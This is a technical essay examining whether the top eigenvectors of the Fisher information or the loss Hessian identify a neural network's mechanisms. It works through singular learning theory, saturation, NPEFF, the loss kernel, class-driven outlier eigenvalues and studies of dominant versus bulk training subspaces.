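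Deleting a part of a network can also do little damage even when the network uses that part, because other parts can take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, discuss three attention heads in the language model GPT-2-small that help it complete sentences with the right name. Deleting all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ji and colleagues found a comparable group in Pythia-1B, eight heads in the first layer whose joint deletion does far more harm than the sum of the single deletions. Changes in the group's summed Fisher traces followed changes in the summed single effects (0.71) but not in the joint effect (0.03). An eigenvector could likewise be part of a mechanism even if removing it does little damage.

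A retention test becomes easier to pass as k grows, and any subspace that contains the weight vector passes it perfectly. A more informative test compares the subspace with others of the same size, such as random ones or ones chosen by weight magnitude. Failure is also ambiguous, since the unbalanced abx model fails even when its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is kept.

The most direct test of the strongest claim is to compare the eigenvectors with known mechanisms, but the test has to allow for eigenvectors that mix mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms lie along perpendicular directions, are equally sensitive, and interact slightly, so that in these two directions F = [ 1  0.01 ; 0.01  1 ]. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1.01 and 0.99, and each is an equal blend of the two mechanisms. If we compared only single eigenvectors with the mechanisms,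 we would count this as a failure, even though the plane the eigenvectors span contains both mechanisms exactly. We would count it as a success if we checked only the plane, but we wouldn't have told the mechanisms apart.

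## The argument that top Fisher directions carry the computation

The hope that top Fisher directions reveal a network's mechanisms rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A weight change that leaves the function alone has zero Fisher, so the directions with nonzero Fisher make up the function.
2. In an average over data, mechanisms that many inputs share add up, while the quirks of single inputs do not.
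3. A larger eigenvalue therefore marks a more important mechanism.
4. The eigenvectors separate the mechanisms from one another.

If all four premises were true, computing the eigenvectors would give a list of the network's mechanisms in order of importance. The premises come from different authors, some of whom do not draw that conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

The 2022 post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes the geometry behind the first premise. If a network with n weights outputs a single number, and that number has to stay the same for one training input, the weights can move only on a surface of n − 1 dimensions. Each further input normally removes at most one more dimension. This corresponds to the limit on the number of nonzero eigenvalues described earlier.

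The gradient of the output on an input, which the post calls a behavioural gradient, is perpendicular to that input's surface. If some of these gradients are linear combinations of the others, the weights are free to move in more directions. The post argues that this usually happens because the network has discarded information. For example, if two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, their behavioural gradients agree for every weight after that layer.

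For a regression model with fixed noise, the Fisher is the average outer product of the behavioural gradients, up to a constant, so a direction has zero Fisher exactly when it is perpendicular to all of them. This holds whether or not the model is at a minimum, because the Fisher doesn't depend on the labels. The post uses the loss Hessian, which is guaranteed to have the same flat directions only for squared error at a global minimum.

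In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) built a research programme on the same comparison. They define a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. Two different functions can have the same training loss but can't both have zero behavioural loss. The original weights always minimise the behavioural loss, even if training stopped early. For language models they suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, which makes the Hessian of the behavioural loss at the trained weights equal to the Fisher.

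The programme starts from the problem that many weight changes do nothing, which makes the weights a poor guide to the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues trace this freedom to three causes:

- Activations in a layer can be linearly dependent. If neuron 1 is always twice as active as neuron 2, one can raise a weight from neuron 1 by 0.1 and lower the matching weight from neuron 2 by 0.2 without any effect.
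- The gradients passed back to a layer can be dependent too. If the later layers use only the sum of two neurons, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing.
- Two ReLU units may be active on exactly the same inputs. One can then mix some of one unit's incoming weights into the other's and undo the change in the next layer.

They expect a description of the network without these ambiguities to be easier to interpret, and they propose a new basis for each layer's activations that removes the first two. This is a reason to discard flat directions, but it doesn't imply that the steepest remaining directions are mechanisms.

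John Wentworth's *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes an experiment on the steepest directions of two trained networks. One first finds the small changes to the training data that would move the first network's weights along the top eigenvectors of its loss Hessian, then calculates how the same changes would move the second network's weights. Wentworth predicted that these movements would roughly match the second network's own top eigenvectors. A match would suggest that the steep directions of both networks reflect the same learned content. But Wentworth conceded that the experiment would not show how to divide that content into individual concepts, so the proposal doesn't depend on the fourth premise.

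### Flat directions, and what is left without them

In *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) work out the first premise exactly for the four-weight, two-path model of the previous section, f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. The task sets a target for each product, for example a₁b₁ = 1.2 and a₂b₂ = 0.8. They call these two parts of the task "features" and impose them one at a time.

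With no target imposed, all four directions are flat. Imposing the first target leaves three flat directions at an exact solution, and adding the second leaves two, which are the rescalings that keep both products the same. Each target raises the rank of both the loss Hessian and the Fisher by one, and the new direction is the one that changes that target's product. Ersoy and colleagues prove the same count for any exact solution at which the gradients of the imposed features are linearly independent.

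Their model also shows why the Fisher can be a better guide than the Hessian. Suppose training adds weight decay (an L2 penalty) of ½β times the sum of the squared weights. For a feature with target η, the penalized minimum is at a = b = √(η − β). The curvature of the penalized loss there is 2(η − β) along the direction that changes the product and 2β along the rescaling direction. With η = 0.8 and β = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 1.0, so the top Hessian eigenvector is the rescaling direction, which has no first-order effect on the function. With noise of variance 1, the corresponding Fisher values are 0.6 and 0. Someone who computes the Hessian of a penalized loss could therefore mistake curvature that comes from the penalty for evidence of what the network computes with.

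So weight changes that don't affect the function have zero Fisher information, but it is less clear that the other directions "make up the function". Ersoy and colleagues compute the Fisher only over the features imposed so far, so each time they impose a feature, they also add a measurement. The ordinary Fisher uses the whole output. In this model it has rank two even if a₂b₂ is left over from the random initial weights and training didn't require it.

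The gap is much wider in a network with more inputs and outputs. Ersoy and colleagues also study two-layer linear networks, and note that some directions with positive Fisher information tilt a learned feature towards one that the network has not learned. To see how many such directions there can be, suppose a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has learned two features. Each feature turns one input pattern into one output pattern, with strength 3 for the first feature and strength 1 for the second. The eigenvalues can be worked out by hand if the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise has variance 1 and the two layers are balanced.

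| Eigenvalue | Number of directions | What a small step changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | strength of the first feature |
| 4 | 2 | links from one feature's input pattern to the other's output pattern |
| 3 | 16 | links between the first feature's patterns and unused ones |
| 2 | 1 | strength of the second feature |
| 1 | 16 | links between the second feature's patterns and unused ones |
| 0 | 164 | nothing, to first order |

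The network has two features and 36 sensitive directions. Ranked by eigenvalue, the second feature is twentieth, behind 18 directions that would create links the network doesn't have. The network's weights have no component along those 18 directions, so deleting them would change nothing. The eigenvalues put the two features in the right order, but nothing in the spectrum distinguishes the features from the directions around them that are only possible changes. The network is linear, so the argument ought to work best here.

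### What second derivatives miss

Moving the weights along a direction with zero Fisher information can still change the function. In the abx model with a = b = 0, the derivative of the output is zero in every direction, so the Fisher information is zero. But raising both weights to t changes the output from 0 to t²x and produces a KL divergence of ½t⁴, which is about 0.03 nats at t = 0.5. Ersoy and colleagues find such directions wherever the penalty has pushed a feature's weights to zero.

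Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of statistics for models of this kind. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, Murfet explains that classical statistics assumes every small change of the weights changes the predicted distribution, so the Fisher has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks break this assumption. Some of the reasons are dull and apply throughout the weight space, such as the rescaling of ReLU layers. Others depend on where in the weight space the network is. At a = b = 0, one can change a alone or b alone without any effect, but not both together. The weights that compute the same function therefore form a cross, which no choice of perpendicular flat directions can describe.

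The theory measures this freedom with the local learning coefficient. Near the trained weights, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like a power of ε, and the coefficient is the exponent. If the loss is a sum of r squares, the volume shrinks like ε^(r/2), so the coefficient is r/2, half the rank of the Hessian. In a single direction where the loss grows like w⁴, the coefficient is ¼, although the Hessian there is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues define a network's effective parameter count as twice the coefficient of its behavioural loss. For the cross, the rank of the Fisher is 0, but the effective parameter count tends to 1 as ε shrinks.

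They prefer to keep ε above zero, because training leaves some noise in the weights that isn't worth interpreting. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Only the first term affects the second derivative at w = 0, so the quadratic approximation there is c²w². With c = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.0025, but the full loss is 0.065, which is 26 times as large. Which description is right depends on how large a change one cares about, and they leave the choice of ε open.

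In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) connects this theory to the Fisher. If the KL divergence from the true distribution grows like t^(2k) at distance t from a singular point along some direction, the Fisher in that direction shrinks like t^(2(k−1)) as t approaches 0. In the abx model, k is 2, and the Fisher along (1, 1) at a = b = t is 2t². The rate at which the Fisher vanishes therefore determines k, but its value at the singular point is zero for every k above 1.

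These results undermine the view that the directions with nonzero Fisher information make up the whole function. They are weaker evidence against the claim about the top directions, because the directions that second derivatives miss rank lowest. In the models of Ersoy and colleagues, these directions also belong to features that the network isn't currently using.

### What averaging over inputs favours

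The second premise follows from the Fisher being an average of one matrix per input. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs is sensitive to one direction they all share and to one private direction of its own, with a sensitivity of 1 in each. If all these directions are perpendicular, the shared one has an eigenvalue of 1 and each private one has an eigenvalue of 0.001. Effects along the shared direction add up even when their signs differ, because the Fisher multiplies each input's score by itself. In an average gradient, opposite scores would cancel.

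This is a good reason to expect general structure in the top Fisher directions and the details of single examples in lower ones. Bernstein and colleagues describe Fisher information as a diagnostic tool for distinguishing generalization from memorization.

However, averaging over inputs favours anything they have in common, including things that nobody would call a mechanism. For example, a bias in the last layer adds the same amount to one class's logit on every input, so it is as widely shared as any part of the network. It can have a large eigenvalue even when it is zero and adds nothing to the logit. A direction can therefore rank highly partly because changing it would disturb many predictions at once, and not only because inputs share it.

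### Confident predictions and rare mechanisms

The third premise is that a larger eigenvalue marks a more important mechanism. This fails when the network is confident. With a single logit z, the factor p(1 − p) from the two-weight model is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.000045 at z = 10, 5,500 times smaller. The more decisively a mechanism settles the answer, the less it contributes to the Fisher matrix, an effect called saturation.

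The top Fisher eigenvector can point along a weight that has little effect on a model's output. Suppose a binary classifier has logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 1. On 999 inputs in 1,000, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and on the remaining input x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. The Fisher is diagonal, with an entry of 0.000045 for w₁ and 0.0002 for w₂, so the top eigenvector points along w₂. But setting w₂ to zero changes the output distribution by an average KL divergence of only 0.00011 nats. Setting w₁ to zero changes it by 0.69 nats, about 6,000 times as much, because the model then gives both classes equal probability on nearly every input.

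A similar problem appears in real language models. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) computes a separate Fisher matrix for each example and rescales them all to the same magnitude. Otherwise, the largest matrices, which usually come from atypical examples, would dominate the analysis.

Measuring changes in the logits instead of the probabilities also avoids saturation. The squared behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues does this if the network's outputs are its logits. In the example above, the entries for w₁ and w₂ become proportional to 0.999 and 0.001, which is the right order. But a change in a logit then counts just as much when it makes no difference to the prediction.

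Top Fisher directions can also miss mechanisms that the network rarely uses. As the previous section noted, a mechanism used on one input in 10,000 has its sensitivity divided by 10,000, so a common but minor influence will usually outrank it. The rare mechanism does matter less for predicting the average loss, but interpretability researchers want to know how the network computes its answers, and this mechanism may entirely explain the answers on the inputs where it is used.

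The simplest remedy is to compute the Fisher only on inputs that use the mechanism, which removes the factor of 1/10,000. Researchers who estimate the local learning coefficient narrow their measurements in a similar way. Murfet describes freezing every weight except those of a single attention head, because a structure that develops in one part of a network may not show up in a measurement of the whole. Choosing the data works well for studying a suspected behaviour, but it is less useful for discovering unknown mechanisms, because one has to know which inputs to choose.

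### Why eigenvectors can blend mechanisms

The fourth premise has some mathematical support. If v and w are different eigenvectors, then vᵀFw = 0. For a regression model, this means that small steps along v and w change the output in ways that are uncorrelated across the data. This is not enough to show that v and w are separate parts of the computation.

But eigenvectors must be perpendicular in weight space, and their effects on the output must be uncorrelated. Mechanisms need not meet either condition. Two mechanisms can share weights, and if one recognises dogs by their ears and another by their fur, they will often affect the same predictions. Principal component analysis applies the same algebra to ordinary data and has the same limitation. The uncorrelated combinations of measurements it finds need not correspond to separate causes.

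Suppose a model has two weights and two mechanisms, one along u₁ = (1, 0) and the other along u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which different inputs use. If the two are equally sensitive, then in suitable units

F = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ = [ 1.36  0.48 ; 0.48  0.64 ]

The Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The top eigenvector, (0.89, 0.45), lies halfway between the two mechanisms, and the other, (0.45, −0.89), is proportional to their difference. Someone who looked only at the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues would report one strong mechanism and one weak one, when there are two of equal strength.

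The same example shows that learning a new mechanism can change the eigenvector associated with an old one. With only the first mechanism, the top eigenvector is (1, 0). Adding the second turns it by 27 degrees, although the first mechanism hasn't changed. Ersoy and colleagues note that this can happen in their models whenever the gradients of the features aren't perpendicular. Even perpendicular mechanisms blend in the eigenvectors if they interact slightly and their eigenvalues are close, as the previous section showed.

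Another objection is that a network can't have more eigenvectors than weights. This is a fairly weak objection in weight space, because a network with a billion weights can have a billion eigenvectors. It is stronger for activations, which have far fewer dimensions. When Matena and Raffel compared several methods on two of their tasks, most could use 2,048 components, but the one based on perpendicular directions in activation space was limited to 960, the number of dimensions available.

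### Splitting the Fisher example by example

Averaging discards the information about which inputs are sensitive to which directions. In the example with u₁ and u₂, an input that uses the first mechanism has the Fisher u₁u₁ᵀ and an input that uses the second has u₂u₂ᵀ. Both mechanisms are plain to see until one adds the two matrices together. Matena and Raffel's method, NPEFF, keeps the matrices separate. It approximates the Fisher of example i as

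F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here hⱼ is a direction in weight space and Wᵢⱼ measures how much example i depends on it. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. The coefficients Wᵢⱼ can't be negative, so one component can't cancel the sensitivity that another adds. Matena and Raffel compress the gradients with random projections to save memory, then recover the directions in weight space by assuming that each involves relatively few weights.

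They applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks. They interpreted each component by looking at the examples with the largest coefficients for it. For instance, one component from a trivia task picked out questions about the year somebody died. Human evaluators saw a common theme in 90% of the trivia components and 78% of the components from a task of sorting questions by topic. In groups of random examples, the evaluators saw one only 1% and 3% of the time, respectively.

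The comparison most relevant to eigenvectors uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the examples' gradients, which finds the eigenvectors of the gradients' average outer product. This matrix is close to the Fisher, but it uses only the model's most likely answer and scales each gradient to the same length. Matena and Raffel also ran G-NPEFF, a variant of their method, on the same gradients, so any difference between G-NPEFF and the SVD comes from how they split the gradients into components.

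Moving the model's weights a fixed distance along a component's direction changes the model's outputs, and the KL divergence measures how much. The table gives the ratio of this divergence on the component's top examples to that on random examples, averaged over components. A ratio of 1 would mean that the move affects the top examples no more than random ones.

| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | SVD of gradients |
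|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 16.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 |
| Topic of a question | 22.0 | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Intent of a request | 12.5 | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Trivia questions | 45.1 | 51.1 | 4.0 |

The perpendicular directions are three to thirteen times less selective than the directions G-NPEFF finds in the same gradients. The second test was whether a component's 16 top examples all share a correct label but don't all receive the same answer from the model. Such a component is probably one of several influences on the answer, and the others sometimes override it. On the sentiment task, 14.6% of G-NPEFF components met this standard, compared with 1.4% of SVD components. Matena and Raffel suggest that the SVD captures broad patterns of variation instead of specific factors.

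Matena and Raffel conclude that the NPEFF directions are causally important to the model's processing. But pushing the weights along a direction tests only sensitivity, and a component's top examples are by construction the ones most sensitive to it. Showing that the direction contributes to the processing would require removing what the weights already have along it. Matena and Raffel also had to choose the number of components. When they increased it, general components tended to split into more specific ones, so the method doesn't determine how many mechanisms a network has.

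### Using larger changes to the weights

NPEFF still depends on derivatives at a single point, so it can miss the same higher-order effects as the Fisher. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) avoids this by moving the weights. The method draws many random sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss, and records the loss on each input for every set. The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses between pairs of inputs. If the loss on two inputs rises under the same changes to the weights, the inputs probably depend on the same parts of the network.

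If two groups of inputs depend on entirely separate weights, and the loss is a sum of one part for each group, the covariance between the groups should be zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, which formed a cluster for each task and a small additional cluster of division problems with an answer of zero. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger. The result fits the prediction, but Adam and colleagues say that they don't understand the model well enough to confirm that it uses separate mechanisms.

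They also applied the method to Inception-v1, an image classifier. Inputs that the kernel grouped together often had similar colours, textures, shapes or content. The larger groups followed an independent hierarchy of word meanings, separating animals from objects and dogs from birds.

If the loss is roughly quadratic, the sampled weights move least along the steepest directions, which a ranking by eigenvalue puts first. Their variance along a direction with loss curvature λ is 1/(τλ + γ), where τ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights towards their trained values. A direction with a large eigenvalue still has a strong effect per unit of distance, but it no longer dominates in the sampling simply because it is steep.

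The results depend on the sampling settings, particularly γ, and computing the kernel for the image classifier took three hours on four high-end graphics processors. Adam and colleagues also stress that the kernel shows correlation, not causation. It identifies inputs that seem to share a mechanism, but finding the weights that implement it takes a further experiment.

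## What the leading eigenvectors contain and what learning does along them

In trained classifiers, nearly all the eigenvalues tend to be close to zero, while a few outliers are much larger. Levent Sagun and colleagues reported in 2016 and 2017 that the number of outliers often equals the number of classes. Their networks had only thousands of weights, and one classified handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 70 units. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, credits them with the observation and notes that the pattern persists in far larger networks.

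Most of these measurements use the loss Hessian, not the Fisher, but the choice seems to matter little for the top directions in small classifiers. In *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared the Hessian with the empirical Fisher on three ten-class datasets. The spans of the two matrices' top ten eigenvectors overlapped almost completely throughout training, although the eigenvalues differed by a factor of ten or more near convergence. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) found that the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which equals the Fisher for softmax cross-entropy, lies mostly along the top Hessian eigenvectors, while the residual part does not.

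### How classes produce large eigenvalues

Papyan (2019) pointed out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* that the outliers come from a second moment of gradients, which earlier researchers had mistakenly called a "covariance". Unlike a covariance, a second moment averages the outer products without first subtracting the mean, so anything that many gradients have in common adds up.

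A made-up dataset shows how large the effect can be. It has 10 classes with 500 examples each, and the gradient on each example is the sum of a part of length 1 shared by the whole class and a part of length 3 unique to that example. All the distinct parts are perpendicular to each other. Each class direction gets a contribution of 1 from 500 of the 5,000 examples, so its eigenvalue is about 0.1. Each example's unique direction gets a contribution of 9 from that example alone, so its eigenvalue is 0.0018. The ten class eigenvalues are therefore more than 50 times as large as the others, even though the shared part makes up only 10% of each gradient's squared length.

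Real class averages also overlap. If the dot product between any two of the ten class parts is 0.2, one eigenvalue rises to about 0.28 and the other nine fall to about 0.08. The largest eigenvalue corresponds to what all the classes share, and the other nine correspond to the differences between classes.

The Fisher has a further level of structure because it draws labels from the model. For a photo of a cat, the sampled label will sometimes be "dog". Papyan therefore groups the gradients by true class and by sampled label, and calls the averages of these groups cross-class means. The true label needs separate treatment. Over all the labels the model might produce for an input, the average score is zero, so the true-label score and the weighted average of the wrong-label scores point in exactly opposite directions. Either one gives the class direction. The full pattern has four levels:

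| What produces the eigenvalues | How many | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all classes | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between class averages | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between cross-class averages | C(C − 1) | 90 |
| Variation among examples within a group | all the others | all the others |

To test this account, Papyan subtracted the matrix for each level in turn and checked that the corresponding feature of the spectrum disappeared.

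Papyan also found that the class directions within a single layer are approximately Kronecker products. The average gradient for cats, for example, is approximately the product of the average activations that cat photos produce at the layer's input and the average error signal at its output. As a weight matrix, this product links a typical cat's activation pattern to the changes in the layer's output that raise or lower the score for "cat". This rank-one form is an empirical finding about the gradients, whereas K-FAC eigenvectors have rank one by construction.

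### Which answer, or how the network works it out

A step along a class direction changes how strongly the network favours one answer on all inputs of that class. The direction needn't correspond to any one reason for the answer, because every mechanism that helps the network recognise cats contributes to the average cat gradient. The number of class directions depends on the labels and hardly at all on the network's complexity. A ten-class network should have about ten outlier eigenvalues whether it has three layers or a hundred.

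So the top eigenvectors of a classifier may mostly encode which answer the network gives, and little about how it arrives at that answer. They would be sensitive directions with an obvious meaning, but not mechanisms in the sense that interests interpretability researchers.

These class directions are not an artefact, because they carry some information about how the network processes its input. In an early layer, for example, the typical activation pattern of a cat photo depends on how the network has processed the photo so far. Papyan also shows that the outliers are related to performance. In multi-class logistic regression, the ratio of outliers to the rest of the Fisher spectrum predicts misclassification. In deep networks, the class averages of the activations stand out more clearly with each layer and become closer to perpendicular.

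### Sloppy models

Models without classes, such as the sloppy models mentioned earlier, also have both large and small eigenvalues. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of these models to systems biology. Researchers there described networks of genes or proteins with large systems of differential equations, but the data could not determine most of the rate constants. Some could vary by many orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit. Yet the models often predicted new experiments well, including the effects of drug regimens unlike those used to fit them. The Fisher eigenvalues of such a model fall geometrically, each a roughly constant fraction of the one before.

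A geometric spectrum has no gap, so it gives no natural cutoff for "the top directions". If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, the tenth is about 500 times smaller than the first, but the drop from the tenth to the eleventh is the same factor of two as every other drop.

Mao and colleagues argue that in deep networks the pattern comes from the task. In images, text and sound, a few directions account for most of the variation, so the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix fall steeply. For a linear regression model with fixed noise, the Fisher equals this matrix up to a constant factor. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the inputs vary most. They are the same before and after training, so they can't reveal anything the model has learned.

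In experiments described by Mao and colleagues, deep networks with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, trained by different methods on the same images, passed through similar sets of predictions during training. Fifty dimensions captured 98% of the structure in the distances between these predictions. Linear models followed similar paths, so a steep spectrum is weak evidence about the inner workings of any particular network.

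### What is known for language models

In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that there are usually more than 10,000 or even 100,000 of them. *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier measurements as showing that only the largest few tens of eigenvalues stand out. If the number of outliers followed the number of classes, a language model would have tens of thousands of outliers, with at least 100 million cross-class averages below them.

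The two needn't conflict, because Papyan's analysis assumes that all classes are equally common, while some tokens are much more common than others. In the made-up dataset above, the eigenvalue of a class is proportional to its share of the examples. Very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, would then probably produce a few large eigenvalues, and the rest would produce a long tail. This is only a guess, but it would fit the spectra measured so far.

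Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, computed Hessian spectra for language models with up to 70 billion weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the eigenvalues on news articles fell off roughly like a power law, and more outliers appeared as the sample of articles grew. Image classifiers don't show this growth. The same model had no outliers on random data, so the outliers depend on the structure of the text as well as on the weights. For the 70-billion-weight model, Granziol ran the estimation method for at most ten steps. This gives at most ten eigenvalue estimates, some of which can be duplicates, so we can't determine from them how many outliers the model has.

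That model also had large negative eigenvalues, as low as about −82,000 on one collection of text. The Fisher has no negative eigenvalues, so the close agreement between the two matrices in small classifiers does not hold here. For Pythia-12B, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of the model's own training data, but remained on text from another source. This is roughly what we would expect if the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the true tokens better on its training data, because the residual term would then average to near zero.

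### Does learning happen along the top directions?

If a network stored what it learns along the top directions, training should move the weights mainly along them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that seemed to support this. They trained several image classifiers and measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay in the dominant subspace, the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. The fraction was small at first but soon rose close to 1.

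The dominant subspace also changed slowly after about 100 training steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept drifting. A small step of size η against the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a step along only the dominant part of g should lower it by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that learning might happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

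One of their controls is a reason to be cautious about inferring mechanisms from this concentration. They used an easily computed proxy for it, the cosine between the gradient and the product of the Hessian with the gradient. The cosine was 0.96 or 0.97 for networks that learned to read digits, and still 0.86 for one trained on digits with random labels. That last network had no general rule to learn, so the gradient can concentrate in a few directions without one.

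Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conclusion directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on digits, a convolutional network on photos and a transformer on film reviews, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once the dominant part made up over 95% of the gradient's length on a running average, they switched to one of two modified updates. One kept only the dominant part of each update, and the other kept only the bulk part, which is perpendicular to the dominant subspace. They recomputed this subspace at every step.

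With dominant-only updates, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. With bulk-only updates, it fell about as fast as in ordinary training. At a dominant share of 95%, the bulk part has only 31% of the gradient's length and a tenth of its squared length, so Song and colleagues had removed most of the gradient with almost no effect on how fast the loss fell. They switched to these updates well before the end of training, when the convolutional network was at 53% training accuracy and the transformer at 69%.

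### A steep valley with a gently sloping floor

Both findings are correct, and a loss with two weights shows how they fit together. Song and colleagues use

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

which is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently along y. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 1000 and 1, so the dominant subspace is the x axis. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the weights are almost on the floor. But the gradient there is (10, 0.5), and 99.9% of its length lies along x.

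The loss at this point is 0.175, of which x contributes 0.05 and y contributes 0.125. Dominant-only updates can remove at most the 0.05, and in practice they remove less, because the random choice of examples keeps pushing x away from zero. With the batches and learning rate that Song and colleagues chose, this noise shifts x by 0.005 in one direction or the other at each step. The descent along x then undoes these shifts, so most of the gradient goes into correcting noise.

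Progress along y is slow but accumulates. Without noise, at the learning rate of 0.0001, a displacement in x halves in about 7 steps and one in y in about 7,000. Gur-Ari and colleagues' calculation is right for a single step, since moving along x lowers the loss most, but not over many steps, because the gain along x doesn't last.

If this explanation is right, removing the noise should remove the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched to computing the gradient on the whole dataset, the share of the gradient in the dominant directions quickly dropped to nearly zero. It jumped back when they returned to random batches. The paths of the weights with and without noise stayed close together, even though the gradients pointed in almost perpendicular directions.

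Without noise, a large learning rate can also produce the alignment. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. In practice, the top curvature often rises to about this threshold and stays near it, while the weights oscillate across the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1 (a threshold of 20), Song and colleagues again found that training stalled with dominant-only updates but worked with bulk-only updates.

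Better optimizers seem to use the same geometry. The table gives effective learning rates for a transformer over its first 1,000 steps, without batch noise. The effective learning rate is how far a step moves along the dominant or bulk part of the gradient, relative to the length of that part.

| Optimizer | Dominant | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
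| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, moved thousands of times further relative to the gradient along the bulk than along the dominant part. Training was faster when the rate along the bulk was higher. Here, too, restricting the updates to the dominant subspace stopped the loss from falling.

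### Speed and stability

Later experiments support the division and suggest that the dominant subspace affects the stability of training. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer with 2 million weights and, after 4,000 steps, multiplied the dominant and bulk parts of each update by separate factors. Varying the dominant factor from 0.1 to 3 barely affected the speed of training, but larger values caused spikes in the loss. Tripling only the bulk part made training much faster, while tripling both parts made it diverge.

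Zhou and colleagues then halved the dominant part and quadrupled the bulk part while training two image classifiers. The classifiers needed 50 passes through the data to reach the test accuracy that ordinary training reached in 200. Two small language models, with 72 million and 134 million weights, trained about twice as fast as with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam. For the language models, they estimated the dominant directions from recent updates, separately for each block of weights, so these directions only approximate the top Hessian eigenvectors.

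Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, found the same split when four copies of a network train separately and average their weights every five steps. Updates restricted to the dominant directions stalled on digits, photos and film reviews, while updates restricted to the bulk kept pace with ordinary training on the digits.

Zakarin and Singh used bulk-only updates from the first step, which is a harder test because the network gets no ordinary training beforehand. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten directions removed, a fully connected network reached 38.6% to 39.0% test accuracy on a small set of photos, compared with 39.7% for SGD. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 directions removed, it reached only 20% to 33%, compared with 40.8% for SGD. Bulk-only training often diverged at large learning rates. The top curvature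 rose throughout bulk-only training but levelled off under SGD, so movement along the dominant directions apparently limits the curvature.

Zakarin and Singh also tried many mixtures of the two parts. A larger bulk part gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came from mixtures that weighted the dominant part relatively more. Song and colleagues' heading "Bulk is where the learning happens" is therefore a fair summary for training loss but too strong for generalization.

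### A different "bulk"

In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) use "the bulk" to mean a different set of directions. They report that training restricted to their bulk fails and that training outside it works as well as ordinary training, which sounds like the opposite result.

Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 4,810 weights to read digits and computed the derivative of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. This matrix, the training Jacobian, shows how a small change in the initial weights affects the final weights. About 3,000 of its singular values were almost exactly 1, and the corresponding input and output directions were nearly identical. Training therefore barely alters a small shift along one of these directions, and the final weights shift by almost the same amount as the initial weights. Belrose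 and Scherlis call the span of these directions the bulk. Moving the trained weights along the bulk had almost no effect on predictions for test images, although it affected predictions for white noise and for images with inverted colours.

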